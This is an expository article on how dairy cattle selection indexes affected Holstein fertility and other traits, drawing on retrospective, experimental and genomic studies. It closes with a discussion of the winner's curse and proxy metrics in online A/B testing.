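| Fat | 48 | 46 | 25 | 21 | 22 |
| Protein | – | 27 | 43 | 36 | 33 |
| Productive life | – | – | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| Somatic cell score | – | – | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Udder, legs and body size | – | – | – | 15 | 14 |
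| Pregnancy rate | – | – | – | – | 7 |
| Calving difficulty | – | – | – | – | 4 |

According to VanRaden, health and fertility were added to selection indexes late because accurate evaluations were lacking for traits with low heritability. Butler and Moore (2018), in *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, add that breeders expected better management to make up for any genetic loss of fertility, but it did not.

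### Thirty years of decline

*Response to alternative genetic-economic indices for Holsteins across 2 generations* (Norman, Wright and Miller, 2010) mainly compares four indexes on the same cows, but it also lists the average breeding values of US Holsteins by year of birth, with cows born in 2000 set at zero. Between cows born in 1971 and those born in 2002, the breeding value for milk rose by 2,645 kg, while the one for pregnancy rate fell every year, from 5.80 to −0.29 percentage points. Each point lost adds about four days to the time a cow takes to conceive, so the whole drop adds roughly 24 days.

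Pregnancy rate then rose for four birth years in a row, reaching 0.07 in cows born in 2006. The next table shows the average yearly changes in the same figures. It stops at 2005 because Norman and colleagues give no later value for productive life.

| Cows born | Milk, kg per year | Productive life, months per year | Pregnancy rate, points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1975 | +68 | +0.35 | −0.13 |
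| 1976–1994 | +87 | +0.24 | −0.25 |
| 1995–1997 | +94 | +0.19 | −0.08 |
| 1998–2002 | +86 | +0.04 | −0.13 |
| 2003–2005 | +66 | +0.28 | +0.09 |

Fertility was already falling among cows born in 1971, and farmers had chosen those cows' parents before the first index was available. The index probably reinforced a preference for yield that breeders already had. Productive life rose throughout the worst years for fertility, presumably because farmers keep cows that milk well. A farmer who tracked only yield and productive life would have seen both improve.

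Somatic cell score was still getting worse in cows born in 2001, seven years after it joined the index. It had only 6% of the emphasis at first, so its case was much like that of feed intake in van der Werf's example, which rose despite its penalty.

### Why did the decline stop?

USDA added fertility to the index in August 2003, and fertility began to rise in cows born that year. The index cannot have started this rise, because a cow's pregnancy lasts nine months and the sires of calves born in 2003 were chosen before it was published. Norman and colleagues allow two years between a new index and its first effect on births, so the first cows affected would have been born in 2005. By then pregnancy rate had already risen by 0.10 and 0.12 points in successive years, and it rose more slowly in the next two, by 0.06 and 0.08 points.

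VanRaden forecast that selection on the 2003 index would raise pregnancy rate by 1.0 point per decade. The actual rise over four birth years was 0.36 points, or 0.9 per decade. This close match does not show that the index was working as planned, because more than half of the rise came too early for the index to have caused it.

Norman and colleagues point instead to USDA's move in 1994 to begin evaluating bulls for the length of their daughters' productive lives. They note that fertility fell more slowly afterward and that the two traits are highly correlated. Farmers tend to cull a cow that fails to conceive, which ends her productive life. USDA also designed the evaluation to strengthen this link. According to eXtension, it credited at most 10 months of productive life per lactation, so a cow gained little by milking for a year and a half without calving again.

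VanRaden's figures give this explanation some support. Among recently tested bulls, the evaluation for pregnancy rate had a correlation of 0.00 with the 2000 index, which gave fertility no weight. An index of yield alone should have a negative correlation with fertility, so productive life and the other newer traits in the index seem to have offset the harm from selecting for yield. But with a correlation of zero, fertility should have levelled off rather than risen.

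The dates do not quite match either. The yearly loss fell from 0.28 points in cows born in 1994 to 0.13 in those born in 1995, but under the two-year rule the 1994 index should not have affected cows born before 1996. Productive life itself hardly improved in cows born from 1998 to 2002, which is odd if breeders were selecting for it strongly enough to slow the decline of a second trait.

Two years may be too short a lag. Farmers choose the sires of their cows, but artificial insemination companies choose the sires of the next bulls, and at that time a generation of bulls took about seven years. A bull bred with the 1994 index in mind would have had most of his daughters in the early 2000s. This would help explain why three trends changed at once in cows born in 2003: the yearly gain in milk dropped from 92 to 70 kg, the gain in productive life rose from 0.12 to 0.27 months, and pregnancy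 rate began to rise. A single shift in the kind of bull that breeders used could produce all three changes, but so could an error in the estimates for the youngest cows, whose records were still incomplete when USDA calculated these figures in 2009.

Selection for productive life is therefore a plausible cause of the slowdown and a possible cause of the turn. The 2003 index caused neither, though it may have helped sustain the rise from 2005.

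### Genes or farm management?

Breeding values are estimates meant to exclude the effects of management, but eXtension considers it impossible to separate the effects of selection completely from those of the changes in feeding and care that accompanied it. The best evidence comes from an experimental Holstein herd at the University of Minnesota. In 1964 the university stopped selecting one line and kept breeding another for high milk yield, managing both the same way. Ma and colleagues report that milk yield and pregnancy rate stayed level in the unselected line for 40 years. In the selected line, milk yield rose and fertility fell almost linearly, as they did nationally.

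Changes in management cannot explain this difference, because both lines experienced them. But the comparison comes from one herd, so it shows what selection did under that herd's conditions. Richer feed or closer attention might have narrowed the gap.

Ma and colleagues also compared the DNA of selected and unselected cows and found 234 regions that showed signs of selection. More than half of these regions contained or were close to genes with a known role in fertility, 198 genes in all. That count is weak evidence by itself, since many genes affect fertility. Stronger evidence is that variants that raised milk yield were more likely to lower pregnancy rate in these regions than across the whole genome. Ma and colleagues suggest that variants that harm fertility spread because they were genetically linked to variants that raise yield, which geneticists call hitchhiking. The Israeli study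 found no such relationship between its marker effects, but it had far fewer animals.

Feeding can turn a tolerable genetic change into a bad one. In the 1990s Ireland imported North American Holstein genes on a large scale. Butler and Moore report that the Holstein share of the national herd's genes rose from 8% in 1990 to 63% in 2001, while the proportion of cows that calved after a single insemination fell from 55% to 44%. The decline came from combining these genes with a grass diet. Breeders had developed the cows for farms that supply energy-dense rations indoors, and on Irish grass they could not eat enough to support their milk yield, so they lost body condition and often failed to conceive.

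Genetic merit and recorded fertility can move in opposite directions. In Israel, Weller and colleagues found that average conception status fell from 55.6 in cows born in 1983 to 46.5 in cows born in 2018. Over almost the same period, the average breeding value for the trait rose by 1.8 points. Something other than the genes under selection must have lowered conception by more than breeding raised it. An Israeli farmer who judged the index by the herd's conception records would have wrongly blamed it for the decline, when it was actually slowing the decline.

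### Can a cow have both?

Cows with similar milk yields can differ in fertility, even though the two traits are negatively correlated. Butler and Moore describe an Irish research herd with two groups of cows that had similar genetic merit for milk and similar milk yields, but different genetic merit for fertility. In the low-fertility group, 36% of heats either passed without visible signs or did not lead to ovulation, compared with 2% in the other group.

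Part of the damage may have come from using a cow's appearance as a proxy. For many years breeders and show judges favoured lean, angular cows because they looked like good milkers, though the look had little to do with milk. Thin cows conceive poorly. In one set of US Holsteins that eXtension cites, 83% of the thinnest cows were not ovulating, compared with 9% of those in the best condition. Fertility is also more strongly linked genetically to body condition than to yield, so eXtension suggests that selecting for an angular look may have done more harm than selecting for milk.

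Breeding for meat can also have side effects. In *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production* (2021), van Marle-Köster and Visser describe beef cattle in which a gene that normally limits muscle growth no longer works. These cattle have far more muscle, but they are less fertile, have more difficult births and lose more calves. Some sheep look much the same because of a different gene, called callipyge. A 1997 study of these sheep found none of the harm seen in the cattle, although their meat is less tender. The side effects depended on which gene produced the muscle, so a breeder could not have predicted them from the gain in muscle alone.

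### The Norwegian comparison

Norwegian breeders have included fertility in their dairy cattle index since 1972, measured as the share of young females that farmers did not need to inseminate again within 56 days. Butler and Moore report that fertility fell across much of the world between 1985 and 2005, while the Norwegian Red breed held roughly steady in the share of cows not needing another insemination, the interval between calvings, and culling for infertility.

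This fits the idea that putting a trait in the index protects it, but Norway differs from the United States in more than its index. The Norwegian Red is a different breed, and Norwegian farmers keep it under different conditions. Scandinavian countries also recorded diseases nationally and selected for health, which could have supported fertility indirectly. There is no comparison population of Norwegian Reds bred for yield alone on the same farms.

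The outcome measures have weaknesses too. Weller and colleagues point out that a cow may not be inseminated again because she has died or the farmer has decided to cull her, not because she is pregnant. The Israeli figures also show that fertility records can stay steady while the genes behind them change. The Minnesota and Norwegian results are most useful together. Minnesota provides a controlled test of how selection for yield affects fertility, but it compares that selection with no selection at all, rather than with a broader index. Norway shows that a national herd can avoid the decline under a broader index, but not that the index was the reason.

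### Genomic selection and a revised trend

Since January 2009, US breeders have been able to use official evaluations based on DNA markers, which estimate a young bull's breeding values before he has any milking daughters. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* reports that within a few years most inseminations used bulls that had only this kind of evaluation. The time between generations of bulls fell from about seven years to less than two and a half. Shorter generations speed up every response to selection, including unwanted ones.

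Genomic selection is especially useful for fertility because one cow's breeding record is a poor guide to her genes. UW–Madison Extension's *Cow fertility in the post genomic era* says that it makes a young animal's fertility evaluations 47 to 52% more reliable than the average of its parents' evaluations. The guide also says that genomic selection helped stop the decline in fertility and that genetic merit is slowly improving. But in Norman and colleagues' figures, the decline had stopped in cows born six years before the first official genomic evaluations.

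Until recently, the national figures for later cows did not show much improvement in fertility either. In April 2025, alongside a new version of the index, the US evaluation moved its zero point from cows born in 2015 to cows born in 2020. The Bullvine, a dairy trade publication, lists the genetic change between these two groups of Holsteins as 752 pounds (341 kg) more milk and 2.31 months more productive life. UW–Madison Extension estimated the change in pregnancy rate at −0.2 points. Pregnancy rate thus appeared to be flat or declining after a decade of genomic selection, although the index had included fertility throughout.

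In August 2026 the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, an industry body that took over the national evaluations from USDA in 2013, revised the way it calculates fertility. Its *August 2026 Evaluation Recap* (2026) reports that the average pregnancy-rate evaluation of Holstein bulls rose by 1.22 points between April and August, although the bulls had not changed. The Council's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026) explains that the old model credited some effects of management to genetics, which made the trend look flat or falling, whereas it rises under the new model.

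Farmers deliberately wait after calving before inseminating a cow again, and the old formula assumed a wait of 50 days, plus a 20-day grace period, on every farm. If a farm chose to wait longer, its cows became pregnant later and looked less fertile than they were. McWhorter (2025), in *Modern Herds, Modern Hurdles*, describes another distortion, which affected young bulls. A bull's most fertile daughters conceive early, so their records arrive first and his evaluation starts too high, then falls as the slower daughters' records arrive. The revised system ignores a daughter's records until 36 months after her birth, so that fertile and less fertile daughters enter the data closer together.

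These corrections are sensible, but the reason for making them calls for some caution. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) lists, as one reason for its review, genetic trends that had moved in unexpected directions for traits under heavy selection. People who look hard for errors only when a result disappoints them tend to find the answer they expected. However, Interbull, an international organisation that checks national evaluations, tested the revised traits and passed them.

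The revision also shows how easily the estimated trend in such a trait can change. The council now estimates the heritability of pregnancy rate at 2.9%, about double its old estimate, but other causes still account for 97% of the variation between cows. A small error about those causes can be larger than several years of genetic change. Earlier estimates also differed. VanRaden reported in 2004 that the breeding value for pregnancy rate had fallen by 1.0 point between 1990 and 2000, while Norman and colleagues reported in 2010 that it had fallen by 1.6 points.

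The long decline before 2000 is unlikely to disappear in the same way. The council dates the management changes behind its revision to the past 20 to 25 years, after most of the decline had happened, and evidence from the Minnesota herd suggests a genetic cause. The upturn in cows born in 2003 is less certain, since it was small and came at about the time those changes began.

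## What would the cows have been like under a different index?

US Holsteins went through only one breeding history, so the national trends cannot show what the cows would have been like under a different index. But a bull that ranks near the top on one index may be mediocre on another, and farm records include daughters of both top-ranked and mediocre bulls. Researchers can therefore sort cows by an index their breeders did not use and compare how the groups turned out. Norman and colleagues did this with four official US indexes and the records of 1,756,805 cows.

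### Re-ranking the bulls

They began with the January 2008 evaluations of 106,471 Holstein bulls, each with at least 35 daughters. An evaluation estimates how far a bull's daughters will differ from the average cow. They scored every bull with four formulas, in which milk, fat and protein are in pounds:

- **1971:** 0.0745 × milk + 1.50 × fat
- **1977:** 0.016 × milk + 1.50 × fat + 1.95 × protein
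- **1994:** 0.7 × the 1977 score + 11.67 × productive life − 29.13 × (somatic cell score − 3)
- **2006:** the official net merit index of that year, which weights twelve evaluations, among them pregnancy rate and stillbirth, and gives milk volume no weight

They then took the same steps for each index:

1. They ranked the bulls and divided them into fifths.
2. They put each cow into one of 25 groups, according to her sire's fifth and her maternal grandsire's fifth. The grandsire represents the breeder's choice of mother, so the groups reflect two generations of selection.
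3. They compared the groups on eight traits from the cows' first lactations, after removing the effects of herd and birth year.
4. They formed a high group of cows with a sire in the top fifth and a maternal grandsire in the top two fifths. The low group had a sire in the bottom fifth and a grandsire in the bottom two. A medium group came from the middle.

The cows were born from 1993 to 1999. Most traits were recorded for all of them, but calving difficulty was recorded for only 692,656 and stillbirth for only 270,564. Removing the herd effect matters because well-run farms may also buy better bulls. With it removed, the comparison is mostly between cows that lived on the same farm.

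The formulas differ somewhat from the indexes that farmers used at the time, because Norman and colleagues based them partly on the economic values of 2006. *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit* (VanRaden, 2006) lists how widely bulls vary in each trait. By those figures, protein has about 43% of the emphasis in the tested 1977 formula, compared with 27% in the original index. Productive life has about 24% in the 1994 formula, compared with 20% originally. The study therefore reproduces each period's list of traits more faithfully than its weights.

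### What the groups were like

The table shows the high group's average minus the low group's.

| Trait | 1971 | 1977 | 1994 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, kg | +1,366 | +1,127 | +755 | +219 |
| Fat, kg | +44 | +50 | +36 | +21 |
| Protein, kg | +31 | +37 | +24 | +11 |
| Productive life, months | +2.2 | +2.1 | +5.8 | +6.3 |
| Somatic cell score (lower is better) | +0.09 | +0.12 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
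| Pregnancy rate, points | −1.7 | −1.4 | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Difficult births, points | −1.3 | −1.5 | −2.4 | −3.8 |
| Stillbirths, points | −2.0 | −0.9 | −2.3 | −4.6 |

Cows that ranked high on the two yield indexes gave much more milk, but they had more udder infection and lower fertility. Each point of pregnancy rate corresponds to about four days, so the high group under the 1971 index took roughly a week longer to conceive than the low group. Under the 2006 index, the high group conceived about five days sooner than the low group and did better on all eight traits.

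Norman and colleagues point out that the milk advantage of the high group is 84% smaller under the 2006 index than under the 1971 index. A reader could easily take this to mean that farmers would have to give up most of their gains in milk. But nearly two-thirds of the narrowing comes from the low groups. Cows in the low group averaged 10,235 kg of milk under the 1971 index and 10,961 kg under the 2006 index. A breeder doesn't choose from the low group, so a more useful comparison is between the two high groups:

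| Trait | High group, 1971 index | High group, 2006 index |
|---|---|---|
| Milk, kg | 11,601 | 11,180 |
| Fat, kg | 419 | 411 |
| Protein, kg | 332 | 325 |
| Productive life, months | 31.8 | 34.2 |
| Somatic cell score | 2.95 | 2.82 |
| Pregnancy rate, % | 28.0 | 29.1 |
| Difficult births, % | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Stillbirths, % | 10.6 | 9.0 |

On these figures, cows chosen by the 2006 index would have given 3.6% less milk and about 2% less fat and protein. They would have stayed in the herd 2.4 months longer and conceived four or five days sooner. The two groups of cows overlap because some bulls rank high on both indexes.

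Norman and colleagues were puzzled that the gap in fat was larger under the 1977 index than under the 1971 index, although the published emphasis on fat hardly changed. The formulas they tested explain part of the difference. The 1977 formula moves most of the weight on milk volume to protein, and VanRaden puts the genetic correlation with fat at 0.60 for protein but only 0.45 for milk volume. With those correlations, the response formula predicts about 8% more fat under the 1977 formula, while the observed gap was 14% larger.

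### Omitted traits that improved

The 1971 and 1977 indexes gave no weight to productive life, difficult births or stillbirths, yet the high groups did better on all three, so correlations with yield can also be favourable.

The improvement in productive life may reflect farmers' decisions more than the cows' health, since farmers tend to keep good milkers. Wall, Brotherstone and colleagues (2003), in *Genetic Evaluation of Fertility Using Direct and Correlated Traits*, cite a British estimate of 0.54 for the genetic correlation between first-lactation milk yield and lifespan. They calculate that it would fall to about 0.21 if lifespan were adjusted for each cow's milk yield relative to her herd's. The two extra months under the yield indexes are therefore weak evidence that high-yielding cows were healthier.

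The calving results are harder to explain. VanRaden gives small favourable genetic correlations, from 0.11 to 0.16, between the yield traits and an index of calving ability. He took them from bull evaluations because no better estimates were available. The stillbirth records are also less representative than the others. They came from only 4,534 herds, compared with 26,106 for yield, and VanRaden notes that in 2006 a single records centre supplied most of the usable data. The high group's advantage fell from 2.0 points under the 1971 index to 0.9 under the fairly similar 1977 index, so differences of about a point in this trait may not mean much.

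### Why did the 1994 index spare fertility?

The 1994 index gave pregnancy rate no weight and still put over 60% of its emphasis on yield. Even so, the high group's pregnancy rate was 0.1 points above the low group's, compared with 1.4 points below under the 1977 index.

Productive life is the likely reason. VanRaden puts its genetic correlation with pregnancy rate at 0.51. He concludes that including it in the index from 1994 had already prevented much of the fertility decline that selection for yield would have caused. He also credits a 1995 change that adjusted yield records for how long a cow had taken to conceive in her previous lactation. Without that adjustment, a cow that was slow to conceive could look like a better milker than she was.

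With VanRaden's correlations, the response formula predicts that the yield weights in the tested index lower pregnancy rate by 0.35 genetic standard deviations per unit of selection intensity. The weight on productive life raises it by 0.18 and the penalty on somatic cell score raises it by 0.03, leaving a net fall of 0.14. The fall would be 0.19 with the emphasis that USDA published in 1994, and 0.38 under the 1971 index. The calculation therefore supports the idea that productive life protected fertility, but it predicts that some decline would have remained.

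Adding a trait like this doesn't always help much. Wall and colleagues compared a UK index of production alone with one that also included lifespan. They looked at each index's correlation with calving interval, the time between one calving and the next. A higher correlation means that high-ranking bulls have less fertile daughters. It was 0.46 for the production index and 0.38 for the broader one. The researchers concluded that selecting on the broader index would bring little or no indirect benefit to fertility.

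Lifespan was about as closely linked to fertility in Britain as productive life was in the United States, so the different results probably come from how much weight the indexes gave these traits. Adding lifespan reduced the UK index's correlation with milk yield only from 0.81 to 0.79, so the index must have ranked bulls in nearly the same order with or without it. In the US comparison, switching from the 1977 formula to the 1994 one shrank the milk gap between the high and low groups by a third.

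### How much of the comparison holds up?

The farmers who chose these cows' sires in the 1990s did not choose at random, so each fifth contains the same number of bulls but very different numbers of cows. Only 2.3% of the cows had a sire in the bottom fifth of the 1971 index, compared with 8.5% for the 2006 index. The 1971 low group therefore contains 23,386 cows, or 1.3% of the total, and the 2006 low group contains 77,839. The high groups are closer in size, at 139,060 and 151,792. The 1971 low group is also a much more extreme set of animals, which is another reason to compare the high groups with each other.

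Farmers' choices probably also affected which bulls ended up in each low group. In the 1990s a bull whose daughters were unhealthy could still be popular if they gave a lot of milk. A bull whose daughters had both poor health and low milk yield would have had few matings and would hardly appear in the data. The low group under the 2006 index would then consist largely of good milkers with poor health and fertility. This fits the group's milk yield, which was only 122 kg below the medium group's. If this is right, the study makes the 2006 index look worse for milk and better for health than it would among unselected bulls.

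The ranking also mixes bulls of different ages. Norman and colleagues describe no adjustment for birth year, and yield had been rising for decades, so older bulls tend to rank low on the yield indexes. The group sizes also suggest this, since 19.5% of cows had a sire in the top fifth on the 1971 index but only 5.6% had a maternal grandsire there. Older bulls also came from a time when cows were more fertile, so part of the 1.7-point gap in pregnancy rate may be due to anything that lowered fertility over those years, including the fashion for thin, angular cows.

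The study shows what the index can do with better information than breeders had. The cows' parents mated in the 1990s, but the bulls' evaluations date from 2008. No farmer in 1995 could have used the 2006 index, because there was no official evaluation for pregnancy rate. The evaluations that did exist were based on fewer daughters.

The study also compared some of the same cows whose records had been used to evaluate the bulls. Suppose a bull has 35 daughters whose average pregnancy rate is 4 points above that of their herdmates. Pregnancy rate has a heritability of only about 4%, so most of that advantage is probably luck, and a simple evaluation would credit him with about 1 point. His future daughters should therefore be about 1 point better than average, but a comparison that uses the original 35 will show a difference of 4. A bull with 2,000 daughters would be credited with about 95%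 of the observed advantage, so the problem nearly disappears. Most of the cows are daughters of widely used bulls, so the overall distortion is probably modest, but it makes the 2006 index look better for fertility than it is.

All the differences among the 25 groups passed a strict test of statistical significance, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the analysis treated each cow as independent. Thousands of half-sisters share a sire, so a few popular bulls could move a group's average.

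These problems affect the size of the differences more than their direction. All four comparisons use the same cows and the same evaluations, and the signs do not depend on how extreme the groups are. The harm to fertility under the yield indexes agrees with the Minnesota experiment. The gain under the 2006 index is also fairly credible, because younger bulls rank higher on that index too, and their lower fertility would have worked against the gain. The 1994 difference of +0.1 is too small to show that the index raised fertility, but it is far enough from −1.4 to suggest that most of the harm had gone.

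### Calculating the answer instead

Breeders usually judge a new index with the response formula, without a retrospective comparison. The table compares the formula's results with the observed differences. The formula's results are based on VanRaden's correlations, assume that breeders know every breeding value exactly, and are given in genetic standard deviations per unit of selection intensity.

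| Index | Milk, calculated | Milk, observed | Pregnancy rate, calculated | Pregnancy rate, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | +0.89 | +1,366 kg | −0.38 | −1.7 |
| 1977 | +0.77 | +1,127 kg | −0.39 | −1.4 |
| 1994 | +0.70 | +755 kg | −0.14 | +0.1 |
| 2006 | +0.51 | +219 kg | +0.13 | +1.2 |

Both methods show the milk gain shrinking with each index and fertility improving as the later indexes add health traits. But the observed drop in milk gain under the 2006 index is larger than the calculated one. The calculated milk response is 57% of the response under the 1971 index, while the observed difference is only 16% of the one under the 1971 index. Observed fertility is also better than calculated for both later indexes. Both gaps are in the direction expected if farmers kept using unhealthy bulls only when the bulls' daughters milked well.

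The correlations could be wrong too. VanRaden describes many of them as compromises between two sets of estimates. He based his own forecast on recently tested bulls born from 1997 to 2000. Among these bulls, evaluations for pregnancy rate had a correlation of 0.27 with the 2006 index, about twice the calculated figure. He multiplied each trait's correlation by the spread of its evaluations and by the expected yearly progress in the index. This gave a forecast gain of 1.4 points of pregnancy rate and 6.0 months of productive life per decade. Milk would rise by 1,720 pounds (780 kg), even though the index gave it zero weight. Norman and colleagues quote the same forecast with only 486 kg of milk, although their other figures match. USDA updated the document twice after 2006, which may explain the difference.

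Norman and colleagues report that a 2009 study by Cunningham and Tauebert estimated the total economic gain from selection under different indexes, using the 2006 economic values and parameters for US Holsteins. The study found that an index limited to yield overstated the gain by 4.4%. Adding body shape traits improved the gain by 0.2%, and an index that also included health and fertility improved it by 3.4%. These percentages are small even though the indexes move fertility in opposite directions, so total profit is a poor guide to side effects, as in van der Werf's Australian example.

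Canada's dairy industry used a calculation of this kind for a new set of weights on health traits. In *Development of a health subindex for genetic selection of bulls and cows*, Bjelland, Crowley and colleagues (2025) combined resistance to mastitis, metabolic disease, fertility disorders and hoof lesions with calf health into one score. Mastitis resistance and calf health together received about two-thirds of the emphasis. They scored 830 Holstein bulls born from 2015 to 2019, then measured how much each trait's evaluation rose, on average, with a one-standard-deviation increase in the score.

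The old health and fertility subindex gave weight to how easily a bull's daughters conceive, but the new one does not. That trait is still forecast to improve under the new subindex, though less than under the old one. Calf health, which would hardly change under the old subindex, would clearly improve. Bjelland and colleagues caution that the forecast does not describe what will happen in Canadian herds, because nobody will select on the subindex alone. They expect it to make up 8% of the national index.

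This method is quick, and it works for traits that farms have only just started to record, such as calf disease. But it compares evaluations only with other evaluations, so its results can't be checked against cows' actual performance. Direct records of fertility are scarce, so fertility evaluations often use information from milk yield, which can make the two traits look more closely related than they are. Wall and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between bulls' evaluations for milk and calving interval, but estimated the genetic correlation at only 0.27. A forecast based on the evaluations would have overestimated the side effect.

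The choice of index also matters more when two indexes rank the same bulls differently. The 2003 and 2006 versions of net merit had a correlation of 0.975 among recently tested bulls, so switching between them would have altered few decisions. *The ideal dairy cow for pasture-based systems* compares national indexes using evaluations from September 2025. Five indexes from North America, Britain and the Low Countries had an average correlation of 0.74 with one another, but only 0.49 with the indexes of Ireland and New Zealand, where cows mostly graze. A farmer who switched from one group to the other would choose many different bulls. *The sensitivity of predicted financial and genetic gains* calculates that assigning different economic values to the same traits would lead herds in different directions over 20 years.

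### Breeding two kinds of cow on purpose

The most direct way to find out is to breed contrasting groups and keep them on the same farm. Researchers in Scotland have done this with the Langhill herd since 1973. SRUC's *Langhill breeding study* describes two lines of about 100 cows each. The select line descends from bulls with high genetic merit for fat and protein yield, and the control line from bulls that are average for the United Kingdom. In 1988 the researchers also divided each line between two feeding systems, so they could test whether the effects of selection depend on diet. One system now provides 1.5 tonnes of concentrated feed per cow each year, and the other 4.5 tonnes.

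SRUC reports that the select line produces 20–25% more than the control line. The control line's yield has also risen, while its health and reproduction have stayed steady. Unlike Minnesota's unselected line, the Scottish control line follows the national average, so it inherits British breeders' progress. The gap between the lines measures the effect of selecting harder for yield than the country as a whole does.

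With herds of this size, researchers can detect only large effects on fertility in a short time. If about 30% of cows become pregnant in a given period, chance alone will typically shift the difference between two groups of 100 by six or seven percentage points. Norman and colleagues found effects of less than two points. Researchers must therefore run an experimental herd for many years or compare animals that are very different genetically.

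Ireland's Next Generation Herd took the second approach. From 2013 to 2016, researchers at Teagasc, the state agricultural research agency, compared cows from the top 5% on the national index with cows of average merit. Each year they randomly assigned 90 elite and 45 average cows to three grass-based diets. Both groups were bred to the same bulls in the same 12-week season. The reported index values for the two groups excluded the performance of the cows and their offspring, which avoids the circularity in the US comparison.

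The elite cows were much more fertile. Sixty per cent conceived at the first insemination, compared with 46% of the average cows, and 93% were pregnant by the end of the season, compared with 83%. They were also 43% less likely to be culled by the start of their fifth lactation. The differences in fertility were similar on all three diets.

*An investigation into the effects of cow genetic background* reports that 36 elite cows had a mean index value of €192 in 2018, compared with €78 for 36 average cows. Fertility accounted for €86 of that €114 gap, and milk for only €11. The experiment therefore shows that selecting strongly for fertility produces cows that conceive more easily on a working farm. It is weaker evidence of what happens to fertility under an index that gives it little weight.

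The elite cows also stayed in better body condition throughout lactation, averaging 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.72. The researchers think this was an indirect result of the weight the index gave to fertility, which would make it a helpful side effect.

Neither herd allows a direct comparison of two indexes. The Langhill lines differ in how strongly breeders selected for yield, and the Irish groups rank differently on one broad index. A direct comparison would need a separate line for each index, each bred for several generations, and breeders would probably have changed the index again before it finished.

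The Irish pattern also appears outside the experimental herd. *The impact of cow genetics on the somatotropic axis in pasture-based systems* describes a study of about 2,600 cows in 35 commercial herds in the south of the country. Cows with better genetic merit for fertility were more likely to be in the target range of body condition, to resume their reproductive cycles early after calving and to have a healthy uterus, and these cows then bred more successfully. The study shows that the pattern is common, but it lacks the experimental farm's control because farmers had chosen the bulls, as in the US study.

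## When does a retrospective test of an index mislead?

Breeders have to test an index on matings that farmers chose for their own reasons. Technology companies have better records, because they usually run an A/B test before changing a website or app. The test shows the new version to a randomly chosen group of users and the current version to another, and measures the effect of the change as the difference between the groups. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 such tests a year.

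Most of a company's product tests last a few weeks at most, but the company wants to know whether people will still be using the product months later. It therefore judges changes by a proxy metric such as clicks, and checks past tests to see whether the changes that raised clicks also kept people subscribed. This check can give a badly wrong answer even though random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and so avoids the problem of better farms buying better bulls.

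### The winner's curse

Companies usually have a decision rule, such as "launch the version that raises clicks the most". In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) compare rules by estimating the total effect each would have had on the company's main outcome if it had decided every past test. The naive method is to add up the measured effects of the versions the rule would have launched.

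The eight tests below are invented. The change's true effect on the outcome is a gain of 2 points in four tests and a loss of 1 point in the other four. Each test splits its users at random into two halves, and luck moves the result in each half up or down by 3 points. The result for the whole test is the average of the two halves' results.

| Test | True effect | First half | Second half | Whole test |
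|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| 2 | +2 | +5 | −1 | +2 |
| 3 | +2 | −1 | +5 | +2 |
| 4 | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 6 | −1 | +2 | −4 | −1 |
| 7 | −1 | −4 | +2 | −1 |
| 8 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose we launch every change with a positive result, which here means the changes in tests 1, 2, 3 and 5. Their measured effects add up to 11, but their true effects add up to only 5. The naive estimate of 11 is too high because good luck in a test makes a change more likely to be launched and is then counted as part of its benefit, a bias called the winner's curse.

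Running more tests doesn't correct the naive estimate. With 8,000 tests in the same proportions, the estimate would be 11,000 and the true value 5,000. Tests with more users would help, because luck averages out, but even the biggest companies have a limited number of users to divide among their tests.

Chou and colleagues' remedy is cross-validation, which chooses the winner with one part of the data and measures its effect with another. In the example, a team using only the first half of each test's data would launch the changes in tests 1, 2, 5 and 6. The effects measured in the second halves of those tests add up to +2. Swapping the halves also gives +2, so the estimate is +2.

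That is lower than the true figure of 5, but it is exactly right for a rule applied to only half of the users' data. With less data the rule makes more mistakes, and here it leads to as many harmful launches as helpful ones. Splitting each test into ten parts, choosing with nine and measuring with the tenth, removes most of this shortfall. Chou and colleagues also prove that if the number of users per test varies at random in a particular way, cross-validation will find the best rule on a fixed list as tests accumulate, even if the tests never get larger.

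A study of 123 past tests at Netflix compared the company's existing decision rule with two that used a new proxy metric. Under the first new rule, Netflix would launch the version with the largest significant gain in the new metric. The second was more permissive, because a significant gain in either the old or the new metric made a version eligible. The naive estimate showed the permissive rule performing much better, but cross-validation showed the two new rules performing about equally well. Both did better than the existing rule, and Netflix adopted the permissive one, which would have increased the total gain by an estimated 33%.

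The evidence for that 33% is moderate. If the new rule were no better than the old one, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 to 9% of the time. The researchers also tried several other rules on the same 123 tests. Picking the best of several rules brings back a mild winner's curse, which cross-validation within each test does not remove.

### When the proxy and the outcome share their luck

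Choosing by clicks and measuring success by subscriptions still has this problem, because both measurements come from the same people. If the group that sees the new version happens to include more of the enthusiastic users, it will click more and keep more of its subscriptions, even if the change does nothing.

Sigerson and colleagues describe placebo tests, in which an analyst shuffles the users from real tests into new groups at random, so that the groups do not differ systematically in which version they saw. Across many placebo tests, the groups that happen to click more will also tend to stay subscribed longer. An analyst who plotted the results would find a strong relationship between the estimated effects on clicks and on subscriptions, although the true effects are all zero.

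This distorts the choice of proxy. For proxies whose measured effects vary equally widely, Chou and colleagues show that the naive credit is proportional to

covariance of the true effects + (2 ÷ M) × covariance between the two measurements across users

where M is the number of users in each group. Only the first term reflects whether raising the proxy raises the outcome. In their simulation's standard settings, M is one million, the true effects have a correlation of 0.8 and the users' measurements have a correlation of 0.4. The two terms are then equal, so a good proxy gets twice the credit it deserves. A useless proxy, with no true relationship to the outcome but a correlation of 0.8 across users, would get the same total credit as the good one.

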